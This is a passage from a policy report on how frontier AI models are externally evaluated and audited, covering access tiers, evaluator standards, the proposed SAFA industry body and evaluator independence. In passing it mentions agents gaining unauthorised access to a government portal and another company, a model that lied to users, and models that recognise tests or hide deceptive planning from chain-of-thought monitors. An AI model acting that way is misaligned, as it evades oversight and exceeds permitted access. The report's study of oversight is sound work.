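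*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out that the Code does not explain what any of this means in practice. A developer could offer a few days of black-box queries and call that appropriate because other developers do the same. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers, who work mainly at universities and policy institutes, propose three access levels to fill the gap:

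- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. It might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, and they equate it with the Code's "best practice".
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors. They equate it with "the state of the art".
- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. It might suit a model with a step change in capabilities, or one whose release depends on the evaluation, and they equate it with "more innovative" processes.

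This is the researchers' own interpretation, and they accept that the standards may change, but it would still give a regulator and a developer something definite to argue about. They treat time separately because an evaluator with only three days to learn a generous set of tools would get little use from them.

An access level (AL) describes what the developer provides, while an assurance level (AAL) describes how much confidence the finished audit justifies. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model for three weeks might still reach only AAL-1, because it would have seen almost nothing of the rest of the company.

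Moving from AL1 to AL2 also creates a conflict with trade secrecy. Evaluators can measure a model's abilities more precisely from its output probabilities than from a sample of its answers, but Charnock and colleagues warn that these probabilities can reveal details of the model's size and architecture. Anthropic withholds architecture even from METR, so a developer with similar concerns may resist grey-box access for reasons unrelated to safety. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards could probably manage the risk. For instance, an interface could let evaluators run certain analyses without giving them the model's parameters.

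### What evaluators ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, wrote AEF-1 as a set of minimum conditions for external evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues), rather than a fixed level of access. This wording works for many kinds of evaluation, but it leaves the evaluator and the developer to argue over what is sufficient.

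SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and another without safety filters or safety training. Its reports disclose which versions it received, when it had access, and whether the access was inadequate. SecureBio also discloses any funding and refuses payment that depends on the results. Developers can read a draft and identify confidential business information, but cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable.

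SecureBio follows these practices for every model assessment, and they include control over its analysis and the wording of its public reports. This seems to conflict with its current work for Anthropic, which in tier one must approve anything SecureBio publishes. The two may be compatible, since SecureBio is reviewing a chapter of a risk report, not testing a model. But if AEF-1 does not cover such reviews, it leaves out much of what embedded evaluators do.

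The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 went further, setting out five conditions: independence, a range of viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation and access. The signatories ask for the same access as senior risk staff, a considerably stronger standard than "sufficient" access. They want developers to embed several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees. They also ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

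The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organisations all signed in a personal capacity. The evaluators among them would benefit from these terms, although that does not make the terms unreasonable. The signatories acknowledge that the list of terms is incomplete and that such terms need to become standardised and enforceable.

Apollo's proposal to organise evaluations around safety claims could make results comparable across developers if they all had to defend the same claims. For example, each company might have to show that its monitors would detect an agent copying itself to an outside server. Evaluators could then compare how many planted attempts each company's monitors missed.

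### What developers ask for

The August 2025 report on third-party assessments from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, uses "confirmation" to mean checking the developer's own work. An assessor might repeat a test whose result was surprising or close to a danger threshold, examine whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving, or trace the reasoning from the test results to the release decision. "Robustness" means testing the same safety claims with different methods, including attempts to break the safeguards.

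The report also covers "supplementation", in which outsiders provide the developer with expertise or extra staff. Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI looks closest to this category. A developer that counted this help as external assessment would make its oversight look stronger than it was.

Developers and evaluators disagree about embedded access, but they agree on other points. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare, and wants more consistent methods, documentation and reporting. The Forum describes practices its members follow or are considering, but does not require members to adopt them.

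The developers and the letter's signatories disagree most clearly about access. The developers would provide "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights, while the signatories want access to whatever senior staff can see. The developers' rule suits repeating one disputed test, which requires little more than the right version of the model, the prompts and the scoring rules. Broader access suits a search for unknown failures, because a minimum-information rule would let the developer decide where to look.

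The developers' list of key elements covers rigour, expertise, access and security, but it omits the right to publish that the evaluators' letter includes. The letter sets no security requirements for the evaluators themselves. A protocol that both sides could sign would need to include such requirements as well as the right to publish.

### Broader standards projects

The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Appia Foundation on 17 June. Appia covers much more than frontier safety, and the members named in the announcement include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. It plans to publish specifications in two layers, one containing requirements and guidance and the other helping assessors check whether the requirements are met. If a developer shows that it meets the relevant requirements, companies that build on its model could reuse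 the evidence instead of starting again. This would save a great deal of work, but a mistake in the original assessment would affect everyone who relied on it.

As of early December 2026, Appia appears not to have published a specification, and it offers evaluators inside a frontier developer a plan but little that they could use. Its executive director described its purpose in terms of AI decisions about loans, schools and jobs.

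Government bodies have also approached the subject cautiously. NIST proposed to draft a general standard for testing AI without prescribing specific methods, because the methods are changing quickly. It would then pass the draft to international standards bodies and have no special influence over the result. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked for an appendix on advanced general-purpose models, whose risks call for tests that narrower systems may not need. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives third-party evaluators more practical guidance. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guidance covers only automated evaluations, so it would not help METR interview an engineer or read a company's incident records.

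### Grading Apollo's agreement with OpenAI

Apollo's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI shows how the AI Assurance Levels apply to a real case. A contract limits the highest level an audit can reach, but the level it reaches depends partly on what the auditors do with their access.

Several terms point towards AAL-2. Four months is longer than most AAL-1 audits would last. Apollo will also see records from training, whereas an AAL-1 auditor would typically have to accept the company's word about how it trained a model.

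OpenAI's control over the material lowers the grade. AAL-2 auditors rely on samples that they assume are representative, but here OpenAI selects the models and the employees. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to detect cherry-picked results, which Apollo would have trouble doing if the selection were favourable. The attestation rule also lowers the grade, because it makes some of Apollo's evidence depend on OpenAI's assurances. And the four agreed claims all concern subversion, whereas an AAL-2 audit would also look at wider practices, such as how the company decides to release a model.

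Apollo will receive checkpoints, but the publicly reported terms do not establish whether it can examine their internal workings or switch off every safeguard. It is unclear whether Apollo will see records of OpenAI's computing use, which could reveal an undisclosed training run. Apollo would also need a way to confirm that the models it receives are the ones OpenAI's staff used.

Under the known terms, Apollo's report on training incentives could approach AAL-2, while its report on the other three claims looks closer to AAL-1. OpenAI could improve the second report's grade by letting Apollo choose models, dates and employees at random. Even small random samples can be informative. During the Hugging Face investigation, a sample of 15 messages was enough to show that most of the relevant transcripts were missing.

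A single grade can also hide important differences. METR's agreement with Anthropic would score unevenly. METR pays its own costs, which Brundage and colleagues require only at AAL-3 and above, but it cannot see the model's architecture and so lacks the full access that AAL-3 requires. Separate grades for access, independence, scope and duration would be more informative, though harder to summarize.

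### Comparable results and shared blind spots

Common rules would help evaluators as well as readers. NPR reports that, without uniform rules, the power dynamic between evaluators and the companies they assess is lopsided. If a developer offered poor terms, an evaluator could cite a recognised minimum, and both would spend less time negotiating. According to MINT Research, the Illinois audit law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish summaries of their audits from January 2028, so a common format should be agreed before then. If every auditor uses its own format, those summaries will be as hard to compare as the model reports of 2025.

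Standardizing the test methods now could do harm, however. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. A standard built on those tests would have kept requiring them after they could no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. Companies might also focus on passing the required tests and neglect risks that the tests did not cover.

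Another weakness of standard tests is that developers may train on the questions. SecureBio therefore keeps some tasks private and compares a model's results on them with its results on the tasks SecureBio shares. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Such methods could let evaluators use the same questions to test several developers' models without revealing them to the developers. However, keeping questions secret does not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research argues that countering this requires white-box access, including when the model does not mention the test in its chain of thought.

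If every developer used the same method, they would all make the same mistakes. Suppose an agreed test relied on reading models' chains of thought, and the newest models had learned to plan a deception without writing it down. Every company would pass, and their matching results would look reassuring. Evaluators with different methods would be more likely to disagree, which would give someone a reason to investigate. The developers' own report makes a similar point, that matching conclusions deserve more confidence when independent parties reach them by different methods.

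The drafts may have the same gaps, because many of the same people wrote them. Conrad Stosz, for example, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, works at Transluce, and helped write both AEF-1 and the paper on assurance levels. Two people who wrote the access levels also contributed to that paper. The overlap should make the drafts easier to combine, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

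Standards should probably cover access, disclosure and publication rights now, and leave most of the testing methods open. A duty to disclose what the evaluator could not see is useful whichever tests the evaluator runs. Evaluators could run a small set of common, hidden tests to allow comparison, and spend the rest of their time on their own methods. Brundage and colleagues similarly favour a standard process that leaves auditors free to choose their methods.

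Rules about access will also become outdated. Even AAL-1 includes reading a model's chain of thought, which would be much less useful if future models did most of their reasoning without words. AEF-1's "sufficient" access would still apply, but people could dispute what it means, just as they could with "appropriate" access in the EU Code. More precise rules would avoid those disputes only if somebody kept them up to date, and the researchers and evaluators who wrote these drafts cannot make developers accept revisions.

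## Industry bodies and the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Developers could keep common rules up to date through a body of their own. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. It shares information and publishes guidance but does not check its members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a second body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which might go further.

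### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in 2024. Its work has three parts: developing good industry practice, advancing the science of AI safety, and setting up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about risks. For the last of these, the member companies signed an agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the three categories it covers:

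- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. Members can share who might be responsible and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by letting a model act autonomously.

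By February 2026, members had shared information that included collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It planned to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

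The update gives no figures for how much members shared and names no model that became safer as a result. Some vagueness is unavoidable, because publishing working jailbreaks would help attackers. But outsiders cannot tell whether every member contributes or one or two do most of the sharing.

### Why sharing threats is not verification

Suppose a developer finds a prompt that defeats its safeguards and passes it to the other members of an industry body. They can try the prompt on their own models and fix any that fail. This makes several products safer, which is in the public interest. However, nobody has checked whether the first developer's safeguards were as strong as it had told its customers, and nobody outside the group learns that they failed.

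Sharing also depends on a company knowing it has a problem. OpenAI had nothing to share about the Hugging Face intrusion until its own monitoring detected it. A verifier would have looked for gaps in that monitoring without waiting for the company to report one.

Published good practice has a similar limit, because someone still has to establish that a developer followed it.

### Hassabis's proposal

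Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a stronger body on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that polices US brokers under a federal regulator. Industry would probably provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

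A model that scored above certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer let others download it. The developer would voluntarily give the body access up to 30 days before release. The body would then work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It could also test for deception and attempts to get around safeguards.

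Developers would help design the first tests. Hassabis wanted the body to eventually write its own tests and keep them secret. Once the process proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the situation were serious enough, the body might also coordinate a slowdown in development.

Requiring models to pass the test would give a bad finding a consequence, which CAISI's agreements do not. However, a review tied to release could miss internal models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. Hassabis wanted frontier developers to maintain strong internal cybersecurity and vet key personnel, but he listed these as practices to encourage, not as part of the test. The proposal also leaves open whether the body would publish its results.

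The proposed authority quickly attracted support, including from rivals. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, among its supporters. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from its first day. Developers would find such an agency harder to ignore, but it would need legislation, while Hassabis's body could start work as soon as a few companies agreed to cooperate. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have it running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

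### How the plan lost its government supervisor

For a few weeks, federal supervision looked likely. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that Bloomberg reported on a White House review of a FINRA-style plan only three days after Hassabis published his essay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan.

The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the draft stalled. The most detailed public account of what followed is *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news outlet The Information. It attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

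OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already talking to one another when Amodei published his essay on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal. That day, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, called the private sector the right place to deal with concerns about AI.

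The name SAFA first appeared on 24 September, in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. By then the plan was for a body without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies still cited FINRA as their model, but FINRA answers to a federal regulator and SAFA would not, so nobody outside the industry would be responsible for rejecting weak rules.

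Prominent leaders might partly compensate for this. According to 李, the working group had discussed Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former Secretary of State. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not formally approached all of these people. Well-known people could embarrass the members by resigning, but could not make them do anything that SAFA's rules did not require.

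### SAFA's reported functions

Accounts differ on who would receive SAFA's support for testing before release. 李 describes support for third-party tests, while ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes direct help for developers testing their own models. Supporting third parties could produce independent evidence, for example if SAFA maintained a set of hidden tests that any qualified evaluator could run. Helping developers would improve their tests, but the public would still have to trust the developers' own accounts of the results.

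Developers currently have wide discretion over which accidents to make public, and when. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that in June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government portal for health statistics. A common reporting rule could set a deadline and specify whom developers must notify.

It would also need a threshold for which incidents developers must report. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the month's events, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds. Requiring a full report on every incident would make the serious cases hard to find, while requiring reports only when damage was proven would leave outsiders unaware of near misses that might have warned them. Altman has said the industry should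 have "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents, but relying on culture would let each company decide what to report.

**Turning pledges into standards.** This may be the most useful of the four functions, because companies have made many promises that outsiders cannot test. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved adept at lying to users during testing. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI deserves credit for the decision, but it set the bar itself. With a common standard, outsiders could see how far the model had fallen short and whether a competitor's model would have passed. A standard could also define "employee-like access", which OpenAI and its critics could not agree on in November.

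**Qualifying auditors.** SAFA would set up a system for certifying audit organisations and individual auditors. Certification could exclude firms that lack the skills, and certified evaluators might win developers' trust faster. But it would also give the developers behind SAFA influence over who was allowed to examine them. The field is so small that, if Barnes were appointed as an adviser, METR's chief executive would be helping to shape the rules under which METR might seek certification.

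The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September addresses some of the same issues. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to work with an outside auditor or evaluator and have a team that checks its controls. Both are to report to an independent board committee, which makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards, according to Business Standard.

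Those meetings could bring SAFA's rules to a wider audience or become a rival venue for writing rules. Their one clear advantage is that Meta and NVIDIA take part. A standard both companies helped write would cover more of the industry, but it might be weaker, given what their chief executives have said about coordinated safety rules.

### What the companies had not decided

When the plan became public in late September, four important matters were open:

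- **Membership.** The working group had not settled who could join or on what terms. It did not expect Meta or most open-source developers to be in the first round of assessments, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA itself would write the criteria for deciding which models needed assessment.
- **Its own testing.** The group was still debating whether SAFA should test models or only support and certify others that do.
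- **Sanctions.** Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers had not been set out. A member that failed an assessment might have to delay a release, or might only receive a letter. Even a strict penalty would have limited force if the member could leave to avoid it.
- **Its relation to CAISI.** Some members of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add further tests to its work. They had not agreed on a division of labour or on how to avoid duplication.

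SAFA could become anything from a second Frontier Model Forum to a private regulator, depending on how its functions and powers are defined. If it tested models itself, it would need secure computers, expert staff and access to its members' most valuable property. If it only wrote standards, it could start with a much smaller staff, but evaluators would still need enough access to apply them. The reported functions do not include a right for auditors to publish their findings, so developers might be the only ones to read the reports of even excellent SAFA-certified auditors.

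One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that founding another organisation might not solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations to answer public concern. That suspicion is reasonable for any such announcement. The best evidence against it would be a published rule that at least one founding company did not already meet.

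SAFA does not appear to have launched as of early December 2026. The companies had hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027, so the plan is not yet late. Some aggregator sites describe SAFA as already operating, but the original reporting describes only a plan under a provisional name. No federal law is about to replace it either. Tam's late-November legal briefing, *United States*, describes several bipartisan bills that would require independent audits, incident reports or tests before release, but Congress had not passed any of them.

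### Rivals as testers

Developers could also test one another's models. They have the expertise, the equipment and a commercial reason to look hard for faults, and each has private tests that the others have not trained on.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They gave each other access through an API, a connection that lets outside software send requests to a model. According to Dataconomy (2025), they reduced some of the models' safeguards for the exercise. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), attempts at self-preservation and willingness to support misuse, among other things. The companies also tested how readily the models made things up.

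OpenAI and Anthropic both published their results on 27 August. They found flaws in each other's models and learned something about how to improve future tests. According to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), part of the purpose was to understand problems that a company's own tests might have missed. The exercise did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, so it could not inform OpenAI's decision about its next major launch.

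Such cooperation can be fragile. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, alleging that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tool for internal testing before the launch of GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* notes that Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from using its models to develop competing products. The dispute concerned product development, not the joint safety tests, but the two are hard to separate because a company that tests a rival's model thoroughly learns what that model does well and can use the knowledge to improve its own.

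In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's models. The proposed terms covered only models already on sale, and each company promised not to retain the other's data. It is unclear whether they completed the deal before OpenAI's security incidents, according to AzerNEWS' *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*. Testing only commercial models would again have left internal ones unexamined. The promise on data would protect trade secrets but, depending on its wording, might also make a disputed result harder to check later.

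On 14 September 2026, Elon Musk suggested a much larger scheme in which xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies would let their competitors run a set of tests on their models before release. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, which draws on a CNBC report, quotes Musk as saying that companies would no longer mark their own homework and that their competitors could raise the alarm. He accepted that the method might be imperfect but thought it would be far more likely to find problems. The other companies had not agreed to the scheme.

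Testing before release would remove one weakness of the 2025 exercise. Including Chinese companies looks unrealistic for now. The US government reportedly had developers withhold new models even from the UK's AI Security Institute, so it would be very unlikely to let Chinese competitors have early access.

Rival developers are also poorly placed to assess one another. A developer might exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor's launch, or overlook one in the hope of receiving the same favour. Readers could suspect either motive and would have trouble telling which applied. A rival with access to a model still learns little about how the developer monitors it, because no company is likely to share its internal messages with a direct competitor.

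A common body could make mutual testing more credible. Each developer could submit private tests to SAFA, whose staff would run them on every member's models and publish the results in a common format. Developers would not need access to one another's models. A company that wrote an unfair test would also have its own model subjected to it. SAFA would have to do some testing itself, and whether it should was one of the questions the working group had left open.

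### Who gets to write the rules

The three companies sell similar products and share an interest in keeping others out, which leaves them open to criticism. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post of 13 September, quoted in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

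Two days later Gomez told a conference in Toronto that solutions should come from the public and government in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He also praised President Trump's opposition to self-regulation, but Trump had called the safety warnings a hoax, and the administration was rejecting new limits on AI at the time. In the United States, the practical alternative to an industry body was therefore no common rules, at least in the short term.

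Cohere competes with the three companies and has an interest in stopping them, but Gomez's point about participation does not depend on that interest. Under the reported plan, companies outside the first round might later have to meet standards they did not help write. Before the end of July, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies had also been lobbying to make Meta and SpaceXAI comply with the government's rules for frontier models. There is a respectable reason to want this, since a safety rule that binds only careful companies puts them at a disadvantage and leaves the least careful one unrestricted, but a company that simply wanted to burden its rivals would ask for the same thing.

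Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have a more specific worry. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Researchers and startups replied that broad access to AI is essential for competition and scientific progress.

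A standard could exclude open models without mentioning them. For example, Hassabis wanted developers to work with the standards body on critical vulnerabilities discovered after release. A rule requiring prompt correction would be easy for Google to follow for closed models, which it can correct on its own servers, but perhaps impossible for an open-weight developer, which cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. This difficulty reflects a real difference in risk, since a dangerous ability in an open model is also harder to contain. But open-model developers should be present when the body decides how much weight to give that difference.

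Hassabis's proposal partly answers these objections. It reserves board seats for open-source representatives and exempts models below the frontier, which would spare most startups and universities. Any organisation could become a recognised frontier developer by building a sufficiently capable model. It is unclear whether SAFA will keep these safeguards from the July proposal, as the companies had not settled its membership rules.

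Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", or protecting an established market position.

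Altman had argued for coordination in broader terms on 15 September, saying the industry needed enough time to develop AI safely. Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace and that each company should take responsibility for its own products. His argument about incentives is hard to accept without qualification, because OpenAI failed to prevent its agents from breaking into another company over the summer, even though it had strong commercial reasons to prevent this.

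How much of a waiver SAFA needs depends on what it does. The Frontier Model Forum already shares information about threats under procedures it designed to comply with antitrust law, which suggests that SAFA could handle incident reports similarly. Common test methods and auditor qualifications resemble the work of standards bodies in other industries, although a rule designed to shut out competitors could still be unlawful. An agreement to slow the improvement of models is much more sensitive, because competitors would be jointly limiting what they offer customers. Amodei's plan includes such limits, and Hassabis's body could have coordinated a slowdown under federal supervision. If SAFA took on that role without a supervisor, the companies would be asking regulators to trust their judgment of both the danger and how to respond to it.

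## Who selects and pays the evaluator

Somebody has to choose an evaluator for each job and pay for the work, whatever rules SAFA or another body writes. Developers currently choose their own evaluators, and experts cited by NDTV see this as a threat to independence. Sometimes the developer also pays the evaluator.

### How honest evaluators can produce biased results

Two honest evaluators can judge the same evidence differently. If a developer's monitoring catches 90% of planted attempts at misbehaviour, one evaluator might reasonably call that adequate and another dangerous. A developer that is free to choose its evaluator will tend to invite the more lenient one. The published record will then favour the developer without containing any false statements.

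An evaluator usually wants to be invited back, partly for the fees and partly for the access. Even evaluators that take no money need access to do their work. METR has acknowledged that concern about being invited back influenced which redactions it contested.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes other pressures on evaluators. An evaluator may depend on one company for most of its contracts, or its staff may hope to work there later. Some evaluators come from AI companies and still own shares they cannot yet sell. Koivula and Tlaie argue that any of these ties can weaken scrutiny without outright fraud. The effect may be as small as an evaluator not pursuing a question.

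### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on selection and payment comes from a two-year trial of factory pollution audits in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the environmental regulator there and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator. To prevent abuse, the state could already revoke auditors' certification for false reports, and it barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common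 kind in the study, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
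- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

False reporting was widespread under the old system. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings.

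The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction came mainly from water pollutants and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. Those that exceeded a limit by more than ten times received a closure warning or lost their utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% for plants only slightly over it.

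Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure the effect of each one. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which is weaker, non-experimental evidence that it helped. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the trial lasted only two years, and that auditors and the people checking them might eventually have colluded.

### How much of this applies to AI

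The Gujarat trial is good reason to expect bias when developers choose and pay their evaluators, but it can't be used to estimate how much. Many of the Gujarat auditors appear to have invented readings. Nobody has shown anything similar among AI evaluators, and METR has published severe criticism of companies that could have blocked publication. There is probably less false reporting for a reform to remove in AI evaluation than there was in Gujarat.

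It would also be harder to check AI evaluators than pollution auditors. No numerical limit comparable to those for pollution establishes whether a developer's monitoring is adequate. A second team can measure the same chimney, but a second team of AI evaluators would need the same confidential access as the first. Still, evaluators could repeat some of each other's work, for example by rereading a random sample of transcripts and counting the warning signs that the original team missed. For its repeat checks, Gujarat used colleges that were not eligible to audit the plants in the study, so they had no reason to discredit a competitor. CAISI or the UK institute could play a similar role.

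Random assignment works best when there are many interchangeable auditors. The Gujarat trial involved 42 audit firms in its first year, and each visit took about a day. An AI evaluator may need weeks just to learn a developer's systems, and a biosecurity specialist cannot replace an expert in deceptive models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors need time to learn about a client.

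Duflo and colleagues note that reputation gives auditors a stronger reason to be accurate in a market with only a few firms. This could apply to METR, which would lose much of its influence if it approved a developer that later caused a disaster. But Duflo and colleagues add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

The biggest difference between Gujarat's plants and frontier developers is legal. The plants had to submit audits, and the regulator could shut a plant down. A frontier developer assigned a demanding evaluator by lottery could cancel the assessment, unless a law or a binding agreement prevented it.

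### Who pays evaluators now

METR's income comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and bars donations from employees of frontier developers. METR was not paid for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free model use from OpenAI for the work. That use was worth less than 1% of the roughly $71 million that donors committed to METR in the six months to August 2026.

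Developers still have some leverage over METR because they let it use their models for free. METR relies on this access for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company could make METR's other work more expensive by withdrawing it. An unpaid evaluator may also accept restrictive terms. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the public summary, although METR approved the final text.

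Transluce has a similar arrangement for its pilot at OpenAI. Transluce and its staff take no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Accenture is in a very different position because Anthropic pays it directly and the two companies also do business together. According to Anthropic (2025), they announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Claude, in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use the model. This partnership may matter more than Accenture's evaluation fee, because a finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales to the businesses it helps to adopt the model.

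The partnership would disqualify Accenture under the evaluators' open letter. Accenture could argue that it meets Anthropic's own requirement of financial and operational independence because it is a large company with many other clients. Readers of its reports would still have good reason to ask about the partnership.

Anthropic acknowledged in September that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. According to The Straits Times, the company said it was paying Accenture itself because the work was urgent, and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". This is a reasonable defence of a temporary arrangement, but Anthropic has set no date for ending it.

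### Evaluators that developers might buy

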